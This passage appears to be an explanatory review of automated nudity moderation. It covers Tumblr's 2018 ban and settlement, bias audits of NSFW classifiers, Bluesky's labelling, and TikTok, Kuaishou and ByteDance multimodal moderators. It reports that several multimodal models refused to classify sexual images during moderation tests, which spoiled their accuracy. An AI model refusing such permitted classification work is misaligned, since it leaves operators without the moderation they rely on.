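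In the settlement, Tumblr agreed to hire an expert to examine the classifier for bias against LGBTQ people, and to look for patterns in about 3,000 old cases in which users had appealed successfully. According to the New York City Commission on Human Rights' *Fiscal Year 2022 Annual Report* (2022), users could now add a written explanation to an appeal, staff would search these explanations for signs of bias, and Tumblr would use the images concerned to retrain both the classifier and the reviewers.

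This is a sensible use of appeals, since each successful one is a mistake that a person has confirmed. But appeals include only errors that users noticed and cared about, and none of the pornography that the detector missed, so retraining on them alone would make the classifier more lenient without teaching it to find more. The 3,000 cases also can't show whether the classifier was biased. If half of them involved LGBTQ users, the classifier might have treated those users worse, or they might have made up half of the people posting borderline pictures, or they might have appealed more often.

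The claim of bias has not been publicly proven. Robertson notes in *Tumblr is settling with NYC's human rights agency over alleged porn ban* that the commission gave no details of its evidence and never filed a formal complaint. Audits since 2024 have measured how other classifiers treat art and women's bodies, but nobody has published such a test of Tumblr's 2018 detector.

### Criticism and users' responses

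The EFF objected to the ban as much as to the software. It argued that Tumblr did not need the ban because it already prohibited illegal content, and that a blunt filter could not deliver the balanced policy Tumblr had described. In its first response, in December 2018, the EFF called the result "mass censorship" of the communities that had made the site worthwhile. Techdirt's *Tumblr's New 'No Sex' Rules Show The Problems Of FOSTA* cited Tumblr as a counterexample to an argument for mandatory copyright filters in the EU, whose supporters had said that platforms were already good at blocking pornography.

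Pilipets and Paasonen studied 7,306 posts about the ban from November 2018 to August 2019. They selected posts with tags such as "censorship" and "flagged" that also mentioned "porn" or "NSFW", so the collection shows what critics complained about but not what share of users agreed. Users protested mostly with screenshots and jokes, which put hidden pictures back in public view as evidence of the filter's mistakes. The protest peaked in December 2018 and fell sharply in January. Sybert (2021), in *The demise of #NSFW*, read 238 posts closely and argues that users were disputing both the policy and the owners' right to govern the site.

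Tumblr's traffic fell by nearly 30 percent in the three months after the ban. The fall doesn't measure the classifier's errors, because a perfect detector would also have driven away the artists who posted pornography and the people who came to see it.

### After the ban

In 2022 Tumblr began to allow nudity again. Vice reports that the change followed a new system of "community labels", with which users mark their own posts as containing sexual content, violence or drug use. This returned much of the judgment to the users who post the pictures and know their purpose, but in 2025 Tumblr acknowledged a new wave of posts wrongly marked "mature". A wrong label does less damage than a ban because people who choose to see such content can still see the post, but it reduces the audience.

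Tumblr still combines software with human review, and its *Digital Services Act* page promises that a person will look at every appeal. In March 2026 its automated system banned dozens of accounts, a different kind of enforcement from the nudity filter. Users said the bans fell disproportionately on trans women, according to *Tumblr's Automated System Failed Again, and Trans Users Are Asking Hard Questions* (2026). Automattic reversed many of the bans as errors but did not say how many accounts the system had wrongly flagged.

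## Audits of off-the-shelf classifiers, 2024–2026

Outsiders could not run Tumblr's detector, so they could not measure its error rate. Since 2024, several research groups have tested published classifiers, which anyone can run, on images whose correct label they knew. The error rates they found vary widely, and much of the variation comes from which harmless images each group chose.

### Harmless photographs of women and men

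In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (2024), Leu, Nakashima and Garcia tested three classifiers that other researchers had used to clean image collections or filter the output of image generators. They ran all three as published, without retraining.

NSFW-CNN is a convolutional network that gives each image five scores: "porn", "sexy", "hentai" (explicit drawings in a Japanese style), "drawings" and "neutral". The researchers counted an image as flagged if its "porn" score exceeded 0.7. The CLIP-classifier is LAION's safety detector, trained on about 242,000 images. It gives each image a single score, and the researchers again used a threshold of 0.7.

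CLIP-distance, the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.5, needs no training. It compares an image's embedding with the stored embeddings of 17 phrases. If the image is too close to any of them, the filter flags it and the user gets a black picture. The developers never disclosed the phrases.

The test images came from two collections in which earlier annotators had labelled people by perceived gender and skin tone. Google Conceptual Captions (GCC) contains pictures gathered automatically from the web, and MSCOCO contains photographs of everyday scenes. Leu and colleagues used only pictures in which everyone had the same perceived attribute, leaving 11,106 from GCC and 11,628 from MSCOCO for the comparison by gender. They treated all these pictures as harmless, so every flag counted as a false positive. As a control, they added 11,685 pictures from the PASS collection,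 which contain no people.

On the control pictures, NSFW-CNN made 10 errors, the CLIP-classifier 1 and CLIP-distance 131. (The paper's table gives NSFW-CNN's rate as 0.397 percent, but 10 errors in 11,685 is 0.086 percent.) The rates rose when there were people in the picture, and mostly when those people were women:

| Classifier | No people | MSCOCO, women | MSCOCO, men | GCC, women | GCC, men |
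|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 0.09% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| CLIP-classifier | 0.01% | 5.1% | 0.8% | 18.5% | 0.7% |
| CLIP-distance | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 5.5% | 4.1% |

In the worst case, the CLIP-classifier flagged nearly one in five harmless pictures of women and about one in 150 of men. The GCC rates account for slightly fewer than the 834 flags the researchers counted for this classifier, but even if every unexplained flag were on a picture of a man, the rate for men would be only 1.2 percent. The women in the flagged pictures were mostly doing ordinary things such as playing sport, eating or posing for a camera. Few men were flagged, and many of them had features that people associate with femininity.

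Some of the GCC flags may be defensible. Nobody had checked GCC for suggestive pictures as strictly as the word "harmless" implies, and Leu and colleagues mention misclassified examples with a more sexually explicit tone. The MSCOCO result is therefore better evidence of bias. On those photographs, the CLIP-classifier still flagged women more than six times as often as men, while CLIP-distance showed no gap, so the bias is not inevitable in such software.

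All three classifiers flagged lighter-skinned people more often than darker-skinned people. The largest gap was again the CLIP-classifier's on GCC, 8.4 percent against 1.9 percent. This evidence is weaker because GCC had only 1,048 pictures of darker-skinned people, compared with 8,607 of lighter-skinned people. NSFW-CNN flagged only one picture of a darker-skinned person in GCC. The researchers also analysed each attribute separately, so a larger share of women among the lighter-skinned people could explain part of the difference. A low false-positive rate is not necessarily good for a group, because a classifier that gives darker-skinned people lower scores in general would also miss more sexual images of them.

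Only GCC had labels for age. The CLIP-classifier flagged 12.3 percent of pictures of people aged 15 to 29, 3.5 percent of those aged 30 to 64 and 1.2 percent of children under 15. CLIP-distance and NSFW-CNN both did worst on children, flagging 9.1 percent and 1.1 percent respectively. Many of the flagged children were babies who were undressed or wearing only a nappy. Neither NSFW-CNN nor the CLIP-classifier flagged any of the 223 pictures of people over 64, but that is too few to show that their error rate for older people is zero.

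### What the heat maps showed

Leu and colleagues then looked for the parts of each picture that had caused the errors. For NSFW-CNN they used Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map of the regions that contributed most to the network's output. For the other two they used RISE, which repeatedly hides random parts of the picture and records how the score changes.

NSFW-CNN's errors clustered around people eating, hands, and women's faces. Bare skin also seemed to matter. The researchers could not tell whether the network linked open mouths with sex or was reacting to close-ups of faces. The CLIP-classifier's heat maps centred on the face in almost every picture. In one picture of a woman beside a man showing much more skin, the hottest region was the woman's face.

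CLIP-distance flagged pictures of sausages, bananas and doughnuts, and its heatmap was concentrated on the hole in the doughnut. Neither of the other classifiers flagged any picture that showed only food. The most likely explanation is that some of the 17 undisclosed phrases describe things with a similar shape.

A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a network's output, but not why they had that influence. The cause may be the training images. If women's faces appear in most of the pornographic images and few of the safe ones, a network could learn to associate those faces with pornography, as Tumblr's detector may have done with drawings. Testing this would require access to the training images, and the networks' developers have published few details about them.

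The audit's main limitation is that it did not measure how often the classifiers missed sexual content. Leu and colleagues had no reliable collection of labelled pornography, and they had ethical objections to downloading and storing one. NSFW-CNN may therefore look like the most reliable of the three classifiers only because it seldom flags anything. The audit also used fixed thresholds. Raising the CLIP-classifier's threshold above 0.7 would lower its flagging rates for everyone, but the audit cannot show how much of the gap between women and men would remain.

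### Art that platforms had removed

A second audit from 2024, by Riccio, Curto and colleagues, measured both kinds of error. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* tested NudeNet, OpenNSFW from Yahoo, and Private Detector, which the dating app Bumble trained on its own data and released.

Their main test set was 143 works of contemporary art showing nudity, all of which a social media platform or other online service had removed between 2016 and 2023. The artists had sent them to Don't Delete Art, a campaign against such removals. About two-thirds were photographs or photorealistic drawings. For comparison, the researchers took 3,173 nudes from WikiArt, an online art collection, and 3,043 pornographic pictures from Reddit. The Reddit pictures were all recent, so that the classifiers were unlikely to have seen them in training. This is the share of each set that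 the classifiers flagged:

| Classifier | Removed art | WikiArt nudes | Reddit pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.0% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW | 47.9% | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector | 21.5% | 7.4% | 72.2% |

Riccio and colleagues counted all the art as harmless, so the first two columns are false-positive rates and the third is recall. Private Detector made the fewest mistakes on art but missed more than a quarter of the pornography. The researchers concluded that it was more permissive towards nudity in general, not better at recognising art.

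The removed works are hard cases by design, because a platform had already objected to every one of them. The rates for art in general are probably closer to those for WikiArt, although OpenNSFW did badly there too. Yahoo built it for photographs, and most of WikiArt's nudes are not photographs. Whether the flags are errors depends on the platform's rules. NudeNet's developers designed it to find nudity, and a platform that bans all nudity would count many of its flags on these works as correct.

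The choice of classifier decided the outcome for most of the 143 removed works. All three classifiers flagged 5 and passed 55, but they disagreed on the other 83. Style also mattered. All three flagged 81 of the WikiArt nudes, including 11 of the collection's 53 works by the painter Zinaida Serebriakova but only 3 of its 54 by Modigliani.

On WikiArt, NudeNet flagged 8.3 percent of nudes of women and 5.5 percent of nudes of men, and Private Detector flagged 7.7 and 4.5 percent, respectively. Yahoo's OpenNSFW flagged 35.0 percent of the women and 35.7 percent of the men. This is the only comparison by gender in these audits that includes OpenNSFW, and it is weak evidence of how the model scores photographs of clothed people.

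Riccio and colleagues tried to improve the classifiers with further training on the WikiArt nudes and the Reddit pornography. All three then scored above 95 percent on new pictures from those two sources. However, the training on older paintings did not carry over to contemporary photographs, and all three passed about 60 percent of the removed art. OpenNSFW rose from 52.1 to 57.9 percent, while Private Detector fell from 78.5 to 57.9 percent.

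Finally, the researchers used CLIP without further training, comparing each picture with phrases such as "Fine Art Nudity" and "Obscene Nudity". CLIP passed 84.7 percent of the removed art and 97.9 percent of the WikiArt nudes, but recognised only 82.8 percent of the pornography. The pornographic pictures it missed showed no intercourse and were mostly of women in refined poses and lighting. The phrases made the test more tolerant of pictures that looked like art, whatever their purpose.

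### UnsafeBench: real and AI-generated images

AI-generated images are a growing share of what most platforms carry. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compares how well classifiers handle these images and images from the web. The researchers searched a collection of web images and a gallery of AI-generated ones for 158 keywords covering 11 kinds of unsafe content, and three of them labelled the results by hand.

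The table gives F1 scores on images in the sexual category. SD_Filter is the Stable Diffusion filter that Leu and colleagues call CLIP-distance, NSFW_Detector is LAION's CLIP-based detector, and MultiHeaded is a detector trained only on AI-generated images.

| Classifier | Real images | AI-generated images | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD_Filter | 0.833 | 0.727 | 0.785 |
| NSFW_Detector | 0.783 | 0.678 | 0.738 |
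| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 | 0.624 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 | 0.757 |

Domain shift again appears to explain the results. NSFW_Detector and NudeNet, which were trained on real images, lost accuracy on generated ones, while MultiHeaded did better on the kind of image it was trained on. Qu and colleagues found that classifiers often missed generated nudity in an artistic style or in a grid of several small pictures. To test this, they turned real images that the classifiers had recognised into oil paintings and grids. The classifiers' success rate generally fell as the style became stronger and the grid finer. However, the test used only 17 original images, some of them violent rather than sexual.

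The four classifiers in the table may have scored slightly worse than a program that flags every image. *KidsNanny* counts 683 sexual and 371 harmless images in this category. If Qu and colleagues scored the same images, such a program would have had an F1 of 0.786, slightly higher than any of the four. The labels are also uncertain. Across all 11 categories, the annotators' agreement was 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An image search for sexual keywords returns many borderline pictures, and people disagree about those.

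### Newer classifiers

*KidsNanny* (March 2026) reran that category with newer detectors. The company behind the paper tested its own product against them and declares the conflict of interest. The results for the other companies' models are still useful because they show how differently detectors can sort the same images. Falconsai and AdamCodd are free vision transformers, and Freepik's model was trained on 100,000 machine-labeled images, according to *Bias at the End of the Score*. The last column is calculated from the precision, the recall and the number of images of each kind.

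| Detector | Precision | Recall | Harmless images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falconsai | 91.2% | 40.7% | 7% |
| AdamCodd | 81.2% | 67.8% | 29% |
| Freepik | 86.8% | 76.1% | 21% |
| NudeNet | 74.0% | 78.2% | 51% |

Falconsai illustrates the gap that Leu and colleagues left open. It had the lowest false-positive rate of the four classifiers but missed almost three in five sexual images. The vendor's own image model detected 89 percent of the sexual images but wrongly flagged 36 percent of the harmless ones.

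The same detectors correctly classified about 99 percent of 11,685 pictures without people, also from PASS. Measured accuracy therefore depends as much on the harmless pictures in the test as on the detector. If 0.25 percent of a platform's images were sexual, 16 percent of the images flagged by Freepik's model would be sexual at its 1 percent false-positive rate from PASS. At its 21 percent rate from UnsafeBench, less than 1 percent would be. Neither figure predicts the model's precision on a real app, where most pictures are harder to classify than landscapes but easier than the results of a search for sexual keywords.

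A paid service can fail in the same way as a free model. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, had people label 1,500 AI-generated images, about one in eight of which were sexual. At a threshold of 0.5, OpenAI's moderation service had 98.2 percent precision and 30.4 percent recall on sexual content. Amazon's Rekognition had 64.7 percent precision and 70.7 percent recall.

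OpenAI's low recall is mostly due to its threshold. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.92, meaning that a randomly chosen sexual image scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 92 percent of the time. Rekognition's was 0.83. Lowering OpenAI's threshold could catch many more sexual images, though with more false alarms, and might well make it a better detector than Rekognition. Giakoumoglou and colleagues suspect that both services were trained mainly on real photographs. In *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that classifiers, including general models such as GPT-4o and Gemini, missed between 4.1 and 36 percent of synthetic nude and sexual images.

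Researchers still use older detectors to judge whether image generators are safe, and several have reported problems with them. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) found that a nudity detector was about 75 to 78 percent accurate and missed 21 percent of the nudity in one image set and 25 percent in another. *ASCG* (2026) reports that NudeNet can label swimwear and sports clothing as unsafe. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) raises NudeNet's threshold to 0.8 because lower settings produce many false positives.

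The name NudeNet also refers to more than one program. Riccio and colleagues describe a ResNet-50, Qu and colleagues list an Xception network, and *KidsNanny* describes a detector that locates body parts. These differences may explain why NudeNet's F1 on UnsafeBench's sexual images is 0.62 in one test and 0.76 in another. An operator who relies on a published error rate needs to know which version it applies to.

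A biased classifier can also distort research on bias. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) used a 2018 detector to compare how often generated pictures of women and of men count as NSFW. If that detector flags harmless pictures of women more often than those of men, as all three of Leu and colleagues' classifiers did on GCC, part of any gap would come from the detector rather than the pictures.

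### A classifier at work on Bluesky

All of these tests used images that researchers had collected. Bluesky, a social network, offers a rare chance to check a classifier in daily use, because it publishes both its users' posts and the labels its moderation service attaches to them. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) covers 10.7 million labelled posts from 2025, 7.4 million of them labelled "porn". Half of those "porn" labels appeared within 5.5 seconds of the post.

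Bluesky sends each image, or individual frames of a video, to a commercial classifier from Hive, the company that Chatroulette hired in 2020. Hive returns scores for about a hundred visual categories. Fixed rules then turn some of those scores into labels, and the rest go unused.

To measure precision, Singh and colleagues judged 111 posts for each label. They agreed that all 111 "porn" posts were unsafe, as were 94 percent of the "nudity" posts and 86 percent of the "sexual" ones. This was a lenient test, because the annotators judged only whether a post was safe or unsafe. A bikini photograph labeled "porn" would have counted as correct if they considered it unsafe for any reason.

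To estimate recall, they judged 1,000 random posts and found 27 unsafe ones. Ten were in categories that Bluesky labels automatically, which include gore and self-harm as well as sexual content, and Bluesky had labeled six of them. With only ten cases, the true recall could be anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent.

The researchers also looked for the cause of the misses. They took 336 unlabelled images that closely resembled labelled ones and ran them through Hive and a public copy of Bluesky's rules. The rules passed 289 of them, and people judged 36 of those to be unsafe. In 22 cases, a relevant Hive score fell just short of the threshold. Scores for women's underwear, for instance, were typically about 0.08 below a threshold of 0.98. In the other 14, Hive had given a high score to a category such as "cleavage" or "general suggestive", for which Bluesky had no rule. Most of the 36 misses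 were thus due to Bluesky's settings, which it could change without replacing the classifier. Lowering the underwear threshold would also flag more people in ordinary swimwear, but Singh and colleagues did not measure how many.

Bluesky's software also mislabeled art. The platform has a separate label for sexual art, which its moderators have mostly applied after users appealed against a wrong automatic label. Nearly 135,000 posts received it in 2025, and half of them waited more than ten days for it. If moderators used the label the same way that year, most of those posts were art that the software had first mislabeled.

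Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, found that Bluesky's system flagged none of 1,000 posts by verified news, science and government organisations. This puts its false-positive rate on such posts below about 0.3 percent. Like the pictures in PASS, these posts are easy cases, so the result is little evidence of how the system handles harder ones, such as a teenager's selfie.

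### From still images to webcam video

None of these groups tested webcam video, but the heat maps suggest that classifiers would make errors on it. Close-up faces, moving hands and people eating are rare in some photo collections but routine in live chat. If a classifier treats a woman's face as evidence of pornography, it would detect that evidence during most of her broadcast.

This difference could make flags much less reliable for women's broadcasts than for men's. Suppose an app has 1,000,000 broadcasts, half by women and half by men, and 0.25 percent of each half are sexual. Suppose its detector finds 90 percent of the sexual broadcasts in each half, and wrongly flags harmless ones at the rates at which the CLIP-classifier flagged MSCOCO photographs. Each group would receive 1,125 correct flags, but women would receive about 25,600 wrong ones and men about 4,000. A flag would therefore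 be right 4 percent of the time for women and 22 percent for men. Moderators who saw only the overall precision, 7 percent, would not notice the difference.

If a classifier wrongly flags someone because of their face, it will keep flagging them in frame after frame and in the next day's broadcast. A platform that bans accounts after several flags would ban these people first.

The audits support some of the Live.me study's results and leave others open. OpenNSFW recognised 94.7 percent of Reddit's pornography, so it detects explicit photographs well. Its recall on Live.me was probably lower, because the study used a high threshold and webcam pictures are often less explicit than posed ones. The hand check by Lykousas and colleagues suggests that few of the flagged people were fully dressed, but it could not reveal bias in how OpenNSFW scores semi-nude people. If OpenNSFW scores a woman in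 a bikini above a shirtless man, women would be over-represented among the accounts the study labelled as producers of adult content. No audit has made that comparison with OpenNSFW.

A platform could compare false-positive rates for women and men itself, using stills from its own streams. It would need to run several thousand harmless broadcasts by women, and as many by men, through the classifier at the threshold it uses. With 3,000 of each, false-positive rates of 1 percent and 0.2 percent would produce about 30 flags in one group and 6 in the other, a difference too large to be explained by chance.

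## TikTok, 2025: large multimodal models in video moderation

Most of the classifiers in these audits are small enough to run on every image. By 2025 TikTok was also moderating videos with a multimodal model, a large language model that accepts images. Such a model can consider a video's title, setting and action together, but it needs too much compute to run on every upload when a platform receives hundreds of millions a day. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes TikTok's solution, a first stage that uses little compute and selects which videos the multimodal model processes. The paper's figures cover many kinds of violation together, not sexual content alone.

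### The router

The first stage, called the router, has a set of "seed" videos that represent known violations. It computes an embedding of each new video and compares it with those of the seeds. A video that is similar enough to a seed goes on to the second stage. The router dropped 97.5 percent of the traffic, and the whole system used 1.5 percent of the computing needed to run the multimodal model on every video.

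*Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail the retrieval system that the router builds on. TikTok engineers trained its embedding model on 430 million videos, 230 million of them with detailed labels. The training pulled together videos with the same violation label and pushed apart videos that looked alike but had different labels. Moderators choose some seeds by hand, and a clustering algorithm finds others by looking for dense groups of similar videos. The system also keeps seeds whose recent matches mostly turned out to be violations. Adding seeds for a new trend takes about a day, compared with five days to retrain a classifier.

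Liang and colleagues checked the system by hand on three trends with 486 videos in total. The system found more than 95 percent of the videos in each trend, while TikTok's classifier found less than 3 percent. However, a trend is a set of similar videos, and the engineers already had examples of each one. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the system finds violations that resemble nothing in the bank.

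### The ranker

The second stage uses a multimodal model called the ranker, which combines an image network with Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The ranker receives the video's visual features and a question about a particular kind of violation, and it must answer yes or no.

Before a language model picks a word, it gives every word it knows a number, called a logit. The system takes the logits for "Yes" and "No", ignores the rest and turns the two into a score with the formula that OpenNSFW also uses, known as softmax:

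score = e^Y / (e^Y + e^N)

Here *Y* is the logit for "Yes" and *N* the logit for "No". Logits of 2.0 and 0.5 give a score of 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or 0.82. Only the difference between them matters, so 12.0 and 10.5 give the same score. Wang and colleagues call this step calibration, but the formula only rescales two numbers. As with OpenNSFW's scores, a score of 0.82 is not necessarily an 82 percent probability.

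The engineers fine-tuned the model on 300,000 examples, split equally among general questions about pictures, descriptions of videos, and labeled moderation cases.

### The offline test

To test the ranker, Wang and colleagues drew 50,000 videos at random from the router's output and had human annotators label them. They compared three models:

| Model | Best F1 | Area under the precision-recall curve |
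|---|---|---|
| Older multimodal classifier | 36.8 | 30.8 |
| LLaVA, without fine-tuning for moderation | 31.3 | 23.2 |
| LLaVA, fine-tuned | 61.3 | 68.7 |

Before fine-tuning, the large model did worse than the classifier it was meant to replace, so the gain came from fine-tuning and not simply from the model's larger size. An F1 of 61.3 could mean that precision and recall were both about 61 percent. The engineers report the "best" F1, which is the highest value at any threshold on the test videos, and this slightly inflates every model's score.

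The test videos came from the router's output, so violations the router dropped do not count as misses. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the router may miss violations but don't estimate how many.

The results give a rough upper bound on the share of videos passed by the router that break a rule. If that share is *p*, a program that flags every video has a recall of 1 and a precision of *p*, so its F1 is 2*p* / (1 + *p*). Any model can match that by lowering its threshold to zero, so its best F1 must be at least that high. The untrained model's best F1 was 31.3 percent, so at most about 19 percent of the test videos broke a rule.

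Of a million uploads, the router passes 25,000. If these have the same mix of videos as the test set, at most about 4,600 of them break a rule. If 8,000 of the million uploads break a rule (an invented number), the router has dropped at least 3,400 of those. A ranker with 61 percent recall would then find at most about 2,800 of the 8,000, or 35 percent, though its recall in the offline test would still be 61 percent. TikTok could estimate how many violations the router drops by labelling a random sample of the dropped videos, a check also missing for Live.me's unflagged accounts.

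### Twelve issues online

Next, TikTok ran an A/B test, sending part of its traffic through the new system and the rest through the old one over the same period. The test covered 12 kinds of violation, which Wang and colleagues do not name. Automatic actions rose by 41 percent on average, and by 22 to 66 percent for individual kinds of violation. Precision rose by 19 percent once TikTok added the ranker.

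Taking more actions helps only if the additional ones are correct, and the effect on harmless videos depends on the starting precision, which the paper does not report. Suppose the increases in actions and precision are both relative to the same old system, which took 1,000 actions. If half of those were right, the new system takes 1,413 actions with 60 percent precision, and wrong actions rise from 500 to about 570. If 80 percent were right, precision reaches 95 percent and wrong actions fall from 200 to about 70.

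An A/B test on live traffic avoids a benchmark's artificial mix of videos and gives good evidence of which system does better on the company's metrics. It cannot show how many violations both systems miss.

The gain for nudity may be smaller than the average. Wang and colleagues write that older classifiers reliably flag explicit content but have trouble with subtler material, such as suggestive imagery. Sexual content remained hard for TikTok's newer audio-visual model. Ye and colleagues found that a version of that model trained mostly to transcribe speech had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.459 on sexual content. A version trained more on understanding sound reached 0.565, although it transcribed less accurately.

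### KuaiMod and user reports

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, uses user reports to evaluate its multimodal moderation model. *VLM as Policy* (Lu, Zhang et al., 2025) describes the model, KuaiMod, which has 7 billion parameters and takes as input a video's frames, title, on-screen text, speech transcript and user comments. KuaiMod describes the video, checks it for a violation, and uses the comments only if the result is still uncertain. Engineers update it daily with a few hundred cases in which its verdict differed from users' reactions and people made the final decision.

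In A/B tests on two of its feeds, Kuaishou stopped promoting videos that KuaiMod flagged as violations. Users reported videos 24 percent less often on one feed and 19 percent less often on the other, which the paper's abstract rounds to 20 percent.

KuaiMod examined only videos that users had already reported more than five times. If Kuaishou had hidden every such video without reviewing it, reports would also have fallen, perhaps by more. The test did not include that comparison, and Lu and colleagues don't say how many harmless videos lost their promotion. Reports also miss violations that viewers enjoy, as probably happened on Live.me.

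KuaiMod's results look much better on a benchmark of 1,000 videos, where it found 84.6 percent of the 422 violations and wrongly flagged about 11 of the 578 harmless videos. But the harmless videos came from a manually reviewed high-quality queue, and users had never reported them. The violations came from videos with many reports, many dislikes or mostly negative comments. The researchers also kept only videos on which the annotators agreed, which removed many borderline cases.

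Even on these easy videos, the false-positive rate was 1.9 percent. At a prevalence of 0.25 percent, that would give a precision of about 10 percent. It therefore makes sense to restrict the model to heavily reported videos, where violations are much more common.

### UNIVID and missed views

ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, has gone further and built its moderation around one model that describes videos in words. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *UNIVID* that it replaces more than 1,000 separate models, each enforcing a particular policy. UNIVID writes a caption of up to 150 words that mentions anything that might break a rule. A filter uses the captions and other signals to pick out risky videos, and a smaller version of the model decides whether to approve each one and identifies any policy it violates.

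Another version compares the caption with about 100,000 descriptions of past violations and shows the model the three closest ones. One of these descriptions, filed under nudity and sexual activity, is of two youths dancing with hip thrusts and other suggestive movements. A moderator can read such a description and disagree with it, which is impossible with a bare score. With past cases to consult, the system caught 53.6 percent of otherwise missed violations, up from 51.1 percent, but its precision fell from 85.4 to 78.3 percent.

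Yang and colleagues report that the rate of missed violations ("leakage") fell from 0.255 to 0.146 percent, a relative drop of 42.7 percent. The rate of wrongful action ("overkill") fell from 35.4 to 22.3 percent, a relative drop of 37.0 percent. Both reductions come from simulations, not an A/B test.

The leakage figure weights videos by views, so one missed video with a million views counts as much as 10,000 missed videos with 100 views each. That reasonably measures how much harmful material the audience sees, but it gives almost no weight to a sexual video that a dozen people watch, even if it shows a child. The figure also depends on how thoroughly the company looked for missed violations, which the paper does not explain.

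The paper doesn't define overkill either. It presumably means the share of actions that were wrong, since a platform could not operate for long if it acted against 35 percent of its harmless videos. On that reading, more than one action in five was still wrong after the improvement. The paper doesn't break down either figure by type of violation.

### Tests on nudity and sexual content

In an early test of general multimodal models on nudity, AlDahoul, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Content Moderation*, used 400 photographs of naked people and 400 ordinary ones. They asked each general model to choose one word from "nude", "porn", "naked", "sex" and "normal". They also ran two systems built for moderation, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's moderation service. All of these models are now out of date, but the pattern is instructive:

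| System | Nude photos missed | Ordinary photos wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 4.25% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.25% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.75% | 4.5% |
| OpenAI moderation service | 33% | 0% |

The general models detected more of the nudity than the systems sold specifically to detect it. OpenAI's service missed 32.6 percent of pornographic sketches but only 7 percent of pornographic cartoons. There were no false alarms in 400 ordinary photographs, which is a good result, but by the 3/*n* rule the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.75 percent.

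AlDahoul and colleagues also tested the general models on video, but only for detecting violence. Gemini 1.5 Pro classified 95.5 percent of 800 clips correctly using one frame in every ten. The researchers suggested that Gemini 1.5 Flash would suit live-streaming platforms because it was fast and accurate on nude photographs, but they did not test it on live streams.

A year later OpenNSFW was still competitive on plain pornography. In *VMODA*, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested it on 1,000 pornographic and 1,000 neutral images, and it classified 93.0 percent correctly. GPT-4o scored 92.7 percent when asked directly whether an image broke the rule. Amazon's and Microsoft's commercial services scored 94.4 and 95.2 percent. Two smaller multimodal models, DeepSeek-VL and MiniCPM-V, were right only about 49 percent of the time. More than 70 percent of their errors were refusals to answer,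 because their developers had trained them to avoid sexual material, which is a serious defect in a moderation tool.

UNIVID's developers found the same problem in a larger test of more than 17,000 videos. They compared each model's caption with a human-checked description of the video and counted how many of the violating events in the description the caption mentioned. The sexual content category includes nudity and sexual exploitation.

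| Model | Sexual violations mentioned | All violations mentioned | Cost per million videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 17.4% | 36.1% | $4,830 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.3% | 55.1% | $3,444 |
| UNIVID, 7 billion parameters | 51.3% | 54.3% | $180 |

Yang and colleagues attribute part of GPT-4.1's low score to refusals, which they put at 12.9 percent. The test scores descriptions of videos, so a model that leaves out a sexual act might still flag the video if asked directly. Gemini also split the reference descriptions into events and judged the captions, which may have favoured Gemini's own captions. Even so, the specialised model did not mention nearly half of the sexual violations.

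Ordinary TikTok videos are harder to classify than collections of nude photographs. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) compares several models with two human annotators on 300 videos, covering all kinds of harm. Gemini did best with sampled frames, reaching 68 percent precision and 52 percent recall. With whole videos, its recall rose to 58 percent but its precision fell to 59 percent. Refusals were rare here, with Gemini blocking two to six videos in each experiment.

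### Putting the written rule in the prompt

Bao and colleagues built VModA so that a platform can change its rule without retraining a model. The operator writes the rule into the prompt, for example "Ensure the image does not contain any pornographic materials." The system queries a multimodal model about the whole image and enlarged regions of it. If this finds no violation, the model describes the objects, then the actions, then any hidden meaning, and the system checks each description against the rule. To get around refusals, the system samples ten answers with settings that vary them, and a second language model combines the usable ones.

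With this procedure, MiniCPM-V's accuracy on the pornography test rose from 49 to 96.2 percent. It missed almost no pornography but wrongly flagged about 7 percent of the neutral images. The paper reports 98.5 percent accuracy for GPT-4o, but the precision and recall it reports, 96.7 percent each, would mean an accuracy of about 96.7 percent on a set with equal numbers of pornographic and neutral images. The version with LLaVA scored 90.2 percent, below OpenNSFW.

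Some apparent errors were mistakes in the labels. When the researchers ran VModA with MiniCPM-V on a larger set of 8,595 images, they reviewed 82 that it had classified as normal, contrary to their labels. They judged that 62 of them were indeed normal, or at least not pornographic. Many were frames from pornographic videos that showed nothing explicit but had been given the label of the whole video. Anyone who builds a test set from video frames risks the same mistake. The review covered only images on which the system and the label disagreed, so it could not find images where both were wrong.

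The best evidence that the wording of the rule matters comes from a test on violent content. Bao and colleagues tested VModA on 300 frames from videos of school bullying. The GPT-4o version flagged 95 percent of them under a rule that described bullying and physical altercations among students, but only 68 percent under a general rule against violence. With the same change of rule, the MiniCPM-V version's rate fell from 78 to 36 percent. Amazon's service, which has fixed categories, flagged 27 percent. All 300 frames were violations, so the test does not show how many harmless school scenes the more specific rule would have flagged.

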